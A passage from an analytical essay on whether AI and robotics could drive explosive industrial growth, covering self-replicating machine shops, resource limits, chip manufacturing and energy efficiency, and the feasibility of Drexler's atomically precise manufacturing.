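The commenter suggested that tiny lathes could lead to full-sized goods if the miniature shops multiplied first. A small share of them could then build somewhat larger machines, which would build larger ones, until the products were as big as anyone wanted. With a doubling time of five weeks, the shops could multiply about a thousandfold in a year, while a full-sized factory that took a year to copy itself would only have doubled.

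Shrinking the machines is promising and requires no new physics. If a one-metre lathe works to within ten micrometres, a 20-centimetre version would have to work to within two micrometres for the same relative accuracy, which is demanding but far coarser than placing atoms. The drawback is that different requirements change at different rates as machines shrink. A smaller furnace loses heat faster relative to its contents, and a solar panel a fifth as wide still takes the same energy per square metre to make if its layers stay as thick.

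The five-week estimate is therefore more plausible for machining than for a whole economy. Present-day solar power has a payback time of 1.6 years, so miniature shops that relied on it would soon run short of electricity. Shops powered by Binder's film might not, because its doubling time is only about two weeks. But the five-week figure is one engineer's rough estimate in a forum comment, and no one has built a machine shop of any size that copies itself.

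### Consumers, ores and permission

One reader asked Binder who would buy all these products, since nobody needs a new car every other day. This objection is partly right if factories produce for consumers. In the standard economic model of saving, the best growth rate for a society is (*r* − ρ)/η, where *r* is the von Neumann growth rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. Estimates of η range from about 1 to 2, so people who discount the future only slightly would reinvest between half and all of their output. Binder calculates that reinvesting half would mean doubling every 20 months.

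Limited consumer demand is a weaker objection when an AI is improving its own hardware. Another reader compared the situation to building automated factories on an alien planet, where they could double regardless of whether the local animals wanted the products. An AI that wanted more chips and power stations would use them itself, as a country building weapons would. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that if two countries start out equal and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have twice the production of the second after two years.

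Raw materials are another obstacle. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that there aren't enough of the resources now in use to produce 30 times as much GDP. That is about five doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would reach that point in about five years.

This is right for oil, and the problem comes much sooner. Binder estimates that building four times the present stock of capital would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal could support many more doublings, but burning it would have catastrophic effects on the climate. An economy that switched to solar power with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year even at the costs expected for 2030, doubling in about a year and a half. Binder agreed with a reader, however, that four hours of storage isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply. Construction delays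 would slow growth further, so an economy that gives up fossil fuels without improving its solar technology would probably take closer to two years to double than one.

Metals are less of a problem. Iron and aluminium are so abundant that they could support an economy many times larger. Copper is scarcer. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now, and it might fall to 0.15% in an economy ten times the present size. Below about 0.1%, most copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the cables would be somewhat bulkier. For the first several doublings, Binder expects poorer metal ores to reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

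Davidson and Hadshar argue that materials can't be a fundamental limit, because the human body shows that a capable machine can consist mostly of abundant elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This is true, but it isn't a good argument about ordinary robots, because bodies grow through molecular machinery and no existing factory can make a working arm from the same ingredients. If factories needed this ability to get past a shortage of metals, further growth would require a technology much closer to nanotechnology.

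Governments could also slow growth, but ordinary bureaucracy affects Binder's result less than one might expect. Even with an average delay of two years for buildings, which corresponds to about four years of construction, the economy would still double in about 17 months. A ban could do more, but Binder argues that bans wouldn't hold, because the work would move to places that allowed it and those places would soon be much richer. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, also covers the argument that competition makes restraint unstable.

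The incentives are real, but the conclusion follows from them less easily than Binder suggests. A country that wanted robot factories would, at least at first, need chips, machine tools and minerals from other countries, which could refuse to sell them. A few governments acting together might therefore delay an industrial explosion for years, though they would have more trouble stopping a large country that already had most of the necessary industries.

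Economic history provides another reason for doubt. Rich economies have had to work hard to keep growing at about 3% a year, so a forecast of 70% or more needs very good evidence. Supporters answer that the supply of workers has limited growth and that robots would remove this limit. *Explosive Growth from AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that standard models do predict accelerating growth once AI has automated all labour, but adds that other bottlenecks may also have shaped past growth. Input-output tables can reveal some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of machinery, but not those that appear only at growth rates well beyond any on record.

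The von Neumann growth rate is also a maximum, which an economy would reach only if every industry expanded in the right proportion and nothing was wasted. The forum user who reposted Fin Moorhouse's (2026) interview thought Binder had shown that an industrial explosion is possible but had said very little about how likely it is. This is fair, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* itself accepts that economists who predict slow growth may be right if AI never fully automates physical work.

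The calculation estimates what would happen after engineers had solved the problems of weak hands, worn-out joints and unreliable suppliers, so it doesn't answer objections about them. Someone who expects the solutions to take twenty years can accept every number in it and start counting the doublings twenty years later.

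## Whether better AI hardware requires atomic precision

If any part of an AI's hardware needs atomic precision, it is probably the chips. Robots, factories and power stations can work well with errors thousands of atoms wide, but the smallest parts of a leading chip are only a few dozen atoms across.

An AI that runs on chips could improve them in four main ways.

| Change | What it involves | Precision needed |
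|---|---|---|
| New designs | Rearranging circuits, memory and connections | No finer than existing factories offer |
| More chips | Building more factories and the machines inside them | No finer than existing factories offer |
| Better manufacturing | Smaller transistors, thinner layers, fewer defects | Finer than now, with some layers a few atoms thick |
| Different devices | Replacing the usual digital transistor circuits | Varies, and some proposals need every atom in its place |

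New chip designs can save a lot of energy, because moving data often takes far more energy than calculating with it. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) list about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit arithmetic operation and about 5,000 for fetching a single bit from external memory. Fetching a whole 16-bit number therefore takes as much energy as roughly 500 operations. A design that reuses numbers already on the chip avoids most of this energy use.

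NVIDIA claims that its Vera Rubin system produces up to ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models write) per megawatt as its previous system. The company chose the model and settings for that comparison, so the typical gain may be smaller. Better transistors could explain only a little of the claimed gain, because the newest manufacturing process at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading chips, cuts power by 24 to 35%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024).

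### How a factory makes a leading chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a polished disc of silicon called a wafer and coats it with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine projects the pattern for one layer of the chip onto the film. Chemicals wash away the film where the light hit it, gases etch the exposed material underneath, and other machines add new layers or fire foreign atoms into the silicon. The fab repeats this cycle until it has built all the transistors and the wires that connect them.

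Processing one wafer involves thousands of steps and can take months, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. Each machine weighs 180 tons and costs about $300 million. A leading fab costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build.

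Names of chip generations, such as "2 nanometre", are marketing terms and don't describe the size of anything on the chip. In the 2 nanometre generation, the gates that switch the transistors are about 45 nanometres apart, and the closest wires are about 20 nanometres apart, or roughly 80 silicon atoms.

Fabs control a layer's thickness much more finely than its width or length. In atomic layer deposition, a gas reacts with the surface until no available sites remain, and then the reaction stops. Each cycle adds at most about one layer of atoms, so engineers can set the thickness by counting cycles, without a machine that positions individual atoms. Room-sized equipment can therefore already make nanoscale parts with nearly atomic precision in thickness.

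### Where single atoms begin to matter

Engineers make silicon conduct better by adding a small number of foreign atoms. At a common concentration of 10^18 atoms per cubic centimetre, a 20-nanometre cube of silicon contains eight of them on average. By chance, some cubes will have five and others eleven, so transistors that should be identical will switch at different voltages.

Manufacturers have mostly avoided this problem without placing the foreign atoms individually. They leave the channel, the part of the transistor that carries the current, almost pure, and wrap the gate around it for better control. But the channel's thickness then matters more. The channels in the newest transistors are sheets of silicon around five nanometres thick, or about nine repeats of the crystal pattern, so one extra repeat makes the sheet about a tenth thicker.

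Transistors can't shrink indefinitely, because electrons leak through very thin barriers. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of the smallest workable gate that range from about 3 nanometres down to 0.5, which is the length of one repeating unit of the silicon crystal. To make billions of gates that small, a fab would need something very close to atomic precision.

Some experimental devices need only partial atomic precision. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems*, describe wires made from a layer of phosphorus about a nanometre thick inside silicon, with roughly one phosphorus atom per square nanometre. The layer has to be extremely thin, but it can conduct even if the design doesn't specify where each phosphorus atom goes. Members of the same group predicted how well a tunnel junction made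 from such layers would conduct, and a later experiment confirmed the prediction. The paper doesn't claim that this is the best technology for AI chips.

### What AI has done for chips so far

Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a learning program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google has since used the program on several generations of its own AI chips. A group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older optimisation programs often did better. Google's team replied that the group had not trained the program on earlier chips and had given it much less computing power.

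Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Google's chip designs are secret. Google's use of the layouts is good evidence that they work, but not that they are much better than the alternatives. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to write and test programs, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip. This was a small change to a circuit that people had already optimised heavily.

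AI also helps run fabs, for example by tracing defects to the step that caused them. In research on new devices, Mamaluy and colleagues propose training machine-learning models to approximate their slow quantum simulations. A computer could then search many transistor designs and run the full simulation only on the best ones. They say nobody has yet demonstrated the complete process.

So far, AI has made modest improvements within an industry that people direct, which is weak evidence of how well a much more capable AI would do. All of Google's improvements were designs that existing fabs could make.

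### Two hardware loops

Forethought distinguishes two ways AI could improve its own hardware, then use the better hardware to improve it further. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research done at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML. The resulting chips run more AI, which does more research. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots also mine the materials and build and run the fabs, so the number of chips grows as well.

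Each loop speeds up over time if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. If twice as much research only made chips 1.5 times better, each round would add less than the one before. Historically, chip research has done much better than this, but that research used laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and returns may fall as chips approach physical limits. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Forethought estimates about a 65% chance that the technology loop alone would accelerate, and about an 80% chance for the production loop. The production figure is higher because that loop doesn't depend on new ideas.

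Some improvements in the technology loop take effect sooner than others. A fab can often start printing a new NVIDIA design immediately, but an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until the new machines are built and installed.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate how far each loop could go. They put the limit for chips at about 200-fold within the present paradigm, which they round to a hundredfold, and at a few millionfold near Landauer's limit, which they round to a millionfold. For production, they start from an estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. If that share rose a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth increased the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, AI chips could use 300,000 times as much energy.

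So an AI could have 300,000 times as much computing power using chips no better than today's. This would take about 18 doublings and an enormous project to cover much of the Earth with solar panels, but it wouldn't require finer manufacturing. Making more chips could therefore increase computing power far more than the factor of 200 from improving chips by familiar methods.

Making chips cheaper would also help more at first than making them more energy-efficient. Ho and colleagues note that the H100, a leading NVIDIA chip in 2023, sold for about $30,000 but would use only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A chip that used no electricity would therefore have reduced the combined cost of chip and electricity by only about a tenth. As chips become cheaper, efficiency will matter more.

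### The energy cost of one operation

Landauer's limit is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information. It equals

*E* = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips can perform up to 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second. That works out to 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or about 50 million times the Landauer limit. The throughput is a peak figure, so real programs will use more energy per operation.

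The comparison understates the chip's efficiency, though, because one operation involves many bits. To multiply two 4-bit numbers, a circuit multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other, which requires 16 AND gates, and then adds the results. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in a simple version. An 8-bit multiplication has 64 of these one-bit products. An AND gate also turns two bits into one, so the inputs usually can't be recovered from the output, and losing that information produces heat. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns for this reason that comparisons between arithmetic operations and the Landauer limit are only qualitative.

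A rough correction is still possible. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it must lose about eight bits. Davidson and colleagues round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. The theoretical minimum is then 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, and the Rubin chip uses about five million times as much.

Reliable digital logic may not be able to reach even this minimum, because random heat would flip bits stored with so little energy. Mamaluy and colleagues put the practical floor at about 100 *k*<sub>B</sub>*T*, or 0.4 attojoules per switch, roughly 140 times the Landauer limit. If each operation takes ten switches, the Rubin chip would use only about 35,000 times as much energy as this floor. Neural networks can tolerate occasional errors, so an AI chip might be able to run somewhat below it.

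### How much of the gap known methods could close

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional digital chips could eventually perform about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They add up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them, using a range of values for each quantity because nobody knows how small or efficient the parts could become. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation).

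They also assume that halving the number of bits quarters the energy. On that assumption, conventional chips could improve on Rubin's 8-bit figure by a factor of about 170. Their energy use would still be roughly 30,000 times the theoretical minimum of ten erasures. Graphics chips have recently doubled in efficiency every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 170-fold improvement would take about 20 years. An AI might do the research much faster, but it would still have to build and test new equipment.

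Some of this improvement needs no finer patterning. The energy to switch a transistor and charge its wire is roughly their combined capacitance times the square of the voltage. Mamaluy and colleagues put a modern transistor's capacitance at 64 attofarads, and the figures in Ho and colleagues imply about 48 more for its wire. At 0.25 volts, instead of the usual 0.7, each switch would take 7 attojoules. A 4-bit operation that needed 300 switches, the middle of Ho's range, would take 2.1 femtojoules, about a thirtieth of what Rubin uses for one.

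This is optimistic, since Rubin's figure includes memory, networking and cooling. Transistors also switch more slowly at low voltage, so the AI would need more chips to do the same work. Some engineers think 0.5 volts is the practical minimum, in which case the saving would be only about eightfold.

Getting the full factor of 170 would require smaller parts. The middle of Ho's range implies gates about 10 nanometres apart, whereas an industry roadmap from 2022 projected 38 nanometres for 2037. The next steps are also modest, with TSMC promising that its A14 process, due in 2028, will use up to 30% less power than its present one. It is generous to place the factor of 170 within "the current paradigm", because no existing machine could print such chips. But 10 nanometres is about 40 atoms, so making them might require much better lithography but not atomic precision.

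An AI could also multiply numbers with analogue circuits instead of digital ones. In one scheme, a capacitor stores a number as electric charge, and the charge controls how strongly a transistor responds to an input voltage, which represents a second number. The resulting current represents their product. Many such currents flow into a shared wire, which adds them, so a few movements of charge replace thousands of switches. Mamaluy and colleagues think such approaches could reduce energy use by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but the transistors would need different properties from those in digital chips, such as a smooth response and very little leakage.

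Their case for leaving digital chips behind looks somewhat overstated. They estimate that current AI systems use 10 to 100 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a thousand femtojoules), and they aim for 0.001 to 0.1. Rubin's peak figure for 4-bit arithmetic is about 0.07 picojoules per operation, or 0.14 for a multiplication and an addition together. Real workloads use more, but part of the targeted improvement seems to have come from ordinary digital chips with lower precision.

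*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) agrees that further large gains will need new devices and materials. It also reports that the energy needed for one useful computation has fallen from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules in modern AI chips. Engineers achieved this reduction without placing atoms individually, although the remaining improvements may be of a different kind.

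It isn't clear what technology could close the last factor of 30,000. Part of the gap comes from the need for reliability, which atomic precision wouldn't remove. Another part comes from wires, whose capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007 because it hardly depends on their size. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go below the limit for ordinary logic. Engineers could try to build it with conventional transistors, which would be very difficult, or with molecular computers, which would need atomically precise manufacturing (APM). The case for needing atomic precision is therefore strongest near the physical limits, but it is unproven even there.

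### Could chip factories hold everything back?

The number of chips may matter more than their quality for the growth of industry as a whole. One commenter on Binder's growth estimates suggested that the supply of leading chips could be the main obstacle to doubling all physical capital, and that doubling their production every year with current technology might be difficult.

Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for slow construction by starting more fabs. For example, if fabs took two years longer to build than other factories and the economy doubled every year, builders would have to start four times as many fabs as current demand justified. The extra fabs are affordable if chips are a small part of the economy.

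The commenter wasn't convinced that money could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought the shortage might appear at the first doubling or only after the fourth. Binder acknowledged he hadn't studied chips in detail and that his data might group chips with a larger industry, which would hide the problem.

The economic importance of chip production depends on how many chips it takes to replace a worker. Binder estimates that one server could replace more than a hundred people, but this relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If replacing each worker took a hundred times as much computing, a $425,000 server would replace little more than one person. Chipmaking would then be one of the largest industries in the economy, and delays in production would slow everything else. Binder expects better software to reduce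 the number of chips needed.

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by a Samsung engineer, makes the most detailed case for a bottleneck. The engineer estimates that if an AI did all office work at ten times human speed, production of leading chips would grow by 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%, doubling in a little over four years rather than a little over five. Humanoid robots would add little, because leading fabs already automate nearly everything except maintenance and repairs.

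The engineer's main reason is that fabs have to learn by making chips. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350, and no simulation can yet predict all such interactions. Some defects appear only when a fab processes a thousand wafers a day. Leading fabs have needed one or two years of trial and error to make enough working chips. EUV machines also take four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine months including installation.

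These are good reasons to expect delays, but they don't show that growth has to stay below 20% a year. A fab can run many experiments at once even if each takes months, and robots could help more at the companies that supply ASML than inside the fabs. The engineer calls the estimate a guess and applies it only to the next two or three years, so someone could accept it and still expect chip production to grow very quickly later.

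Chipmakers can also expand faster when customers pay for it. TSMC expected five fabs to start increasing production of 2-nanometre chips in 2026, and said it was doubling how fast it adds advanced capacity, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026). But a leading fab takes years to build, so TSMC must have started most of these well before 2026. An AI that suddenly wanted ten times as many chips would have to wait for new fabs to be built.

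*Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth from a semiconductor-industry perspective* points out that the chip industry has used its own improved products for decades and has grown faster than the world economy, but not explosively. This is a good reason not to assume that every feedback loop leads to explosive growth. However, people still did much of the work during this period, as they did during the growth of computing power in general.

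Another commenter on Binder's work asked whether the shortage would affect all chips or only the most advanced ones, since older ones might be much easier to produce in large numbers. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines. If each of the three generations since has cut power by about 30%, the older chips would need roughly three times as much electricity for the same work. An AI that couldn't get enough EUV machines might therefore use less precise chips and build more power stations to run them.

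## Whether atomically precise manufacturing can work

Almost every claim about what nanotechnology could do for an AI goes back to one set of calculations. Drexler (1991) analysed machines with molecules for parts in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, and followed it in 1992 with the textbook *Nanosystems*. Nobody has built the factory the book proposes, or even one of its gears, so people can judge the design only from calculations and from experiments on much simpler things.

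### Drexler's factory, step by step

The factory would take in a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting machinery would pick out the required molecules, turn them to face the same way and move them into a vacuum. Other devices would convert them into reactive fragments, small groups of atoms that readily form new bonds.

Reactive fragments are hard to control in ordinary chemistry because they react with almost anything they touch. In the factory, each one would sit at the tip of a stiff tool, away from anything else it could react with. The tool would press the fragment against a chosen spot on an unfinished part, the fragment would bond there, and the tool would pull away. Repeating this would build the part out of diamond-like material, a few atoms at a time.

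Mills would do most of this work. They would carry tools and parts past each other on belts and rollers, and each tool would perform the same operation every time. For unusual parts, the factory would use programmable arms. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler's arm would be 30 nanometres wide and 100 long, with 49 parts and about four million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. After using up a tool, the arm would draw it back through its hollow core and send up a fresh one.

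The mills would produce blocks up to a micrometre across. Successively larger arms would join these into bigger blocks until the product was about 20 centimetres wide. Most of the later machines would never handle single atoms. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's illustration that if every component consisted of a thousand smaller ones, building a car from molecules would take only ten levels of assembly.

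The factory depends on this division of labour, because one arm working alone would need billions of years to build anything as heavy as a steel gear. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) states that earlier proposals, including Drexler's, gave too little detail to estimate how difficult such factories would be in practice.

The table shows some of the capabilities Drexler claimed, mostly as Open Philanthropy lists them, with a comparison for each.

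| Capability | Drexler's figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in placing molecules | About 0.1 nanometres | A carbon-carbon bond is 0.154 nanometres long |
| Heat from making 1 kilogram in an hour | 1.1 kilowatts | A small electric heater |
| Volume of a logic gate | 10⁻²⁶ cubic metres | A cube as wide as the wire spacing on a "3 nanometre" chip is about 1,400 times larger |
| Energy lost when a gate switches | Less than 10⁻²¹ joules | Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules |
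| Computing per watt | 10¹⁶ instructions a second | NVIDIA's Rubin system peaks at 7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations a second |
| Strength of large components | More than 50 gigapascals | A strong steel reaches about 2 gigapascals |

Drexler's computers would use sliding rods instead of electric currents. A knob on one rod would block another rod or let it pass, much as a transistor does with a current. The estimated energy dissipated per gate operation is below Landauer's limit, so the gates would have to use reversible computing.

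### How stiff the tools must be

Even Drexler's short, thick arms would wobble a little from heat. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the standard formula for the size of the wobble:

σ² = *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*<sub>s</sub>

where σ is the typical distance of the tip from its intended position, *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is the thermal energy, and *k*<sub>s</sub> is the arm's stiffness, or how much force it takes to push the tip a given distance sideways.

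At room temperature, *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre. Then

σ² = (4.1 × 10⁻²¹) / 10 = 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres

so σ is about 0.02 nanometres, or roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon-carbon bond. The tip would be a full bond length out of place in a given direction only about 4 times in 100 trillion. With an arm one-tenth as stiff, σ would be 0.064 nanometres, and the same error would happen about once in 60 attempts. Making the arm ten times as stiff therefore reduces this kind of error by a factor of several hundred billion.

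But a reaction might go wrong well before the tip is a full bond length out of place. If an error of half a bond length were enough to spoil it, the stiffer arm would fail about once in 6,000 attempts, which is far too often. Quadrupling the arm's stiffness to 40 newtons per metre would bring the rate back down to 4 in 100 trillion. This seems achievable for a short, thick arm, because a single carbon-carbon bond has a stiffness of about 440 newtons per metre when stretched. Freitas estimates that a diamond-like rod 10 nanometres long would wobble by about 0.01 nanometres if it were 1 nanometre wide, but by 0.10 nanometres if it were only 0.3 nanometres wide.

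Drexler calculated that a mature system might make one error in 10¹⁵ operations. A diamond block of one cubic micrometre contains about 1.8 × 10¹¹ atoms. If every operation placed one atom, about one block in 5,700 would contain an error, and discarding the faulty blocks would waste little. At one error in a trillion operations, a rate Drexler gave in a popular account, about one block in six would be faulty.

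Early machines could be much less accurate. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes Drexler's "minimal assembler", which would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms and could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At that rate, about four out of five copies would have every atom in the right place. But the same rate would put some 1,800 errors into every cubic micrometre of diamond, so a factory for large products would need a much lower error rate.

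These calculations suggest that thermal wobble doesn't rule out atomically precise manufacturing (APM). But they cover only errors of position, and the fragment also has to react as intended once it arrives.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

The best-known attack on Drexler's idea was about this second step. It came from Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene, in *Scientific American* in 2001.

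Smalley's "fat fingers" objection was that a machine couldn't fit enough fingers into the space where a chemical reaction happens. A reaction involves about ten atoms at once, and controlling all of them would take a finger for each, with the fingers also made of atoms. His "sticky fingers" objection was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and not come off.

Drexler answered that his machines wouldn't need so many fingers, because the tool holds one reactive fragment and bonds already keep the neighbouring atoms of the workpiece in place. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, suggests that about three atoms at the tip would be enough, and gives the example of microscopes whose probes end in a single carbon monoxide molecule. Drexler answered the sticky fingers objection by citing experiments in which researchers had already put individual atoms where they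 wanted them.

Stickiness is still a constraint. A tool releases its fragment only if the workpiece binds the fragment more strongly than the tool does, so a tool that works on one material may fail on another. Smalley's argument is therefore strong against a universal assembler that can build anything, but much weaker against a factory that uses a few carefully chosen reactions.

In 2003 Drexler wrote Smalley two open letters, and the chemistry magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between them. Smalley now argued that precise chemistry would need something much like an enzyme, a protein that guides molecules through a reaction. Enzymes need water, which would rule out many of the materials Drexler wanted to use. But mechanosynthesis in a vacuum wouldn't use enzymes, because the molecular fragments would be reactive enough to bond when a tool pressed them into place.

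Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate with Smalley, but none of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed suggested that it settled whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible. These judgements are compatible, because Drexler could answer both of Smalley's objections without showing that a complete factory would work.

### Surfaces, friction and heat

Richard Jones, a physicist and the author of *Soft Machines*, knows Drexler's proposals much better than most critics. He expects more from soft, lifelike molecular machinery than from tiny diamond gears. He worries mainly about the gears' surfaces, friction and heat, which matter more in small machines because smaller parts have more surface relative to their volume.

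Atoms inside a crystal have neighbours on every side, but atoms at the surface have unused bonds. They may rearrange themselves to bond with each other, so a part might not keep its designed shape. On one common silicon surface, for example, the top atoms settle into a pattern that repeats at seven times the spacing of the crystal underneath. A gear tooth whose surface rearranged like this would no longer fit its neighbour.

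The usual answer is to cover the surface with hydrogen, which uses up the spare bonds. This works well for diamond, and *Nanosystems* has a section on the stability of surfaces. But hydrogen can't cover the tip of a working tool, since the tip has to react. The smallest and most strained parts would also need to be checked individually, because the stability of a large diamond is little evidence that a part a few atoms thick would be stable.

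Rintamaki considers friction the most serious problem. He objects that one of Drexler's models of sliding surfaces ignores how the surfaces bend under the forces between them. This matters most for logic rods and other parts that slide past one another, and least for building solid blocks. In Drexler's favour, *Nanosystems* predicted that some atomically smooth surfaces would slide with hardly any friction, and experimenters confirmed this superlubricity in 2004, although a low-friction surface in a laboratory is much simpler than a factory full of bearings.

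More friction than expected would slow the factory down before making it useless. Suppose all of the factory's 1.1 kilowatts of heat came from drag proportional to speed. If this drag were a hundred times stronger than Drexler calculated, the factory could run at a tenth of the speed and give off the same amount of heat. Making a kilogram would then take ten hours instead of one hour, which is still very fast. But slowing down wouldn't help if the parts stuck together when they stopped. Small losses in every motor, gearbox and bearing could also add up to much more than anyone has calculated.

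Some of Drexler's figures are plausible only for a single tiny device. He estimated that electric motors could convert more than 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre, ignoring friction and electrical resistance, but his cooling system could remove only about 10¹¹. A solid block of these motors would therefore have to be at least 99.99% efficient to avoid overheating. A factory could spread the motors out to keep them cool, so the power density of one motor is a poor guide to the power of a large machine.

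Wear is another difficulty. Drexler assumed that a molecular part either works or fails at once, because a single misplaced atom can stop it. This assumption makes reliability easier to calculate, and if it holds, the factory could switch off a broken part and use a spare. Rintamaki agrees with Yudkowsky's criticism that some failures might be slower and harder to detect. The factory would then need sensors and regular testing as well as spares.

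More calculation can't settle all of this, because exact simulation is impossible. In Rintamaki's example, a computer that used ten points for each direction in which each atom could move would need 10⁹⁰⁰ points to describe 300 atoms. Chemists use approximations instead, but the fast ones are less accurate, and those that assume fixed bonds can't describe bonds forming or breaking. Rintamaki concludes that simulations are better at showing that a design will fail than at showing that it will work.

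### Objections to free-living replicators

Many objections to nanotechnology are really about "grey goo", microscopic robots that operate in the open and copy themselves from whatever they find. One online critic lists many reasons why such robots couldn't compete with bacteria.

A machine that built metal parts in air or water by adding aluminium atoms one at a time would end up with aluminium oxide, because each new atom would react before the next one covered it. Corrosion that only marks the surface of a large object can also destroy a very small one. A robot made mostly of metal would struggle to find enough metal to reproduce, since even algae often run short of iron.

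A sealed factory avoids most of these problems. Its operator would supply purified chemicals, keep air and water out, and coat any product that might corrode. The critic also points out that ordinary electric motors, which use magnetic fields, work badly at small sizes. Drexler's motors use electric charge instead, and engineers already make small motors of this kind with chip-manufacturing methods.

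The vacuum is a harder problem for a free-living robot. It would have to bring in food and push out waste without letting in stray molecules, and the critic expects it to leak and its pumps to use too much energy. *Nanosystems* proposes seals and molecular pumps for this, but nobody has built them. A desktop factory could use ordinary vacuum pumps for most of the pumping, though it would still have to bring molecules in from a liquid.

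It is unclear how a robot with a diamond shell could grow, because removing carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature is very difficult. A defender suggested making the shell from folding panels with airtight joints. The robot would build a folded copy inside itself, join the copy's panels to its own, and then separate. The critic doubted that the joints would be airtight. A factory wouldn't need this method because it could open a door.

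| Problem | For a sealed factory | For a free-living replicator |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments that react wrongly or stick to tools | Serious | Serious |
| Surfaces that rearrange | Serious | Serious |
| Friction and heat | Serious, but slower operation may help | Serious, and slower operation makes it easier for bacteria to compete |
| Corrosion | Mainly a problem for finished products | Serious |
| Scarce elements | The operator supplies them | Serious |
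| Making food and energy from the surroundings | Unnecessary | Serious |

Some of the critic's arguments, if correct, would apply to the factory. Enzymes change shape as they work, which helps them grip molecules and drive difficult reactions. The critic argues that a rigid tool can't do this and has no way to detect whether its reaction has succeeded. The claim about detection seems too strong, because atomic force microscopes detect changes at a surface by measuring the force on a rigid tip. It is unknown whether a molecular arm could make such measurements a million times a second.

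Cells contain nothing like Drexler's rigid tools, but natural selection could easily have failed to produce them even if they are possible. A commenter on *the hard limits of hard nanotech* notes that *Nanosystems* is mainly about things biology doesn't already do.

### What experimenters have built

In 1990, Don Eigler and a colleague at IBM published the first famous demonstration that people could position single atoms. They used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which brings a very sharp metal tip close to a surface, to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM" on nickel at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so the experiment gave little evidence about whether strong objects could be built this way.

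A Japanese group came much closer to mechanosynthesis in 2003. In a vacuum at 78 kelvin, they gently pressed the tip of an atomic force microscope into a silicon surface, removed a chosen silicon atom, and later put one back. Silicon atoms bond strongly to each other, so the group had broken and made strong bonds by mechanical force. Rintamaki calls their paper perhaps one of the most important in the history of APM. The result is good evidence that mechanosynthesis is possible in principle.

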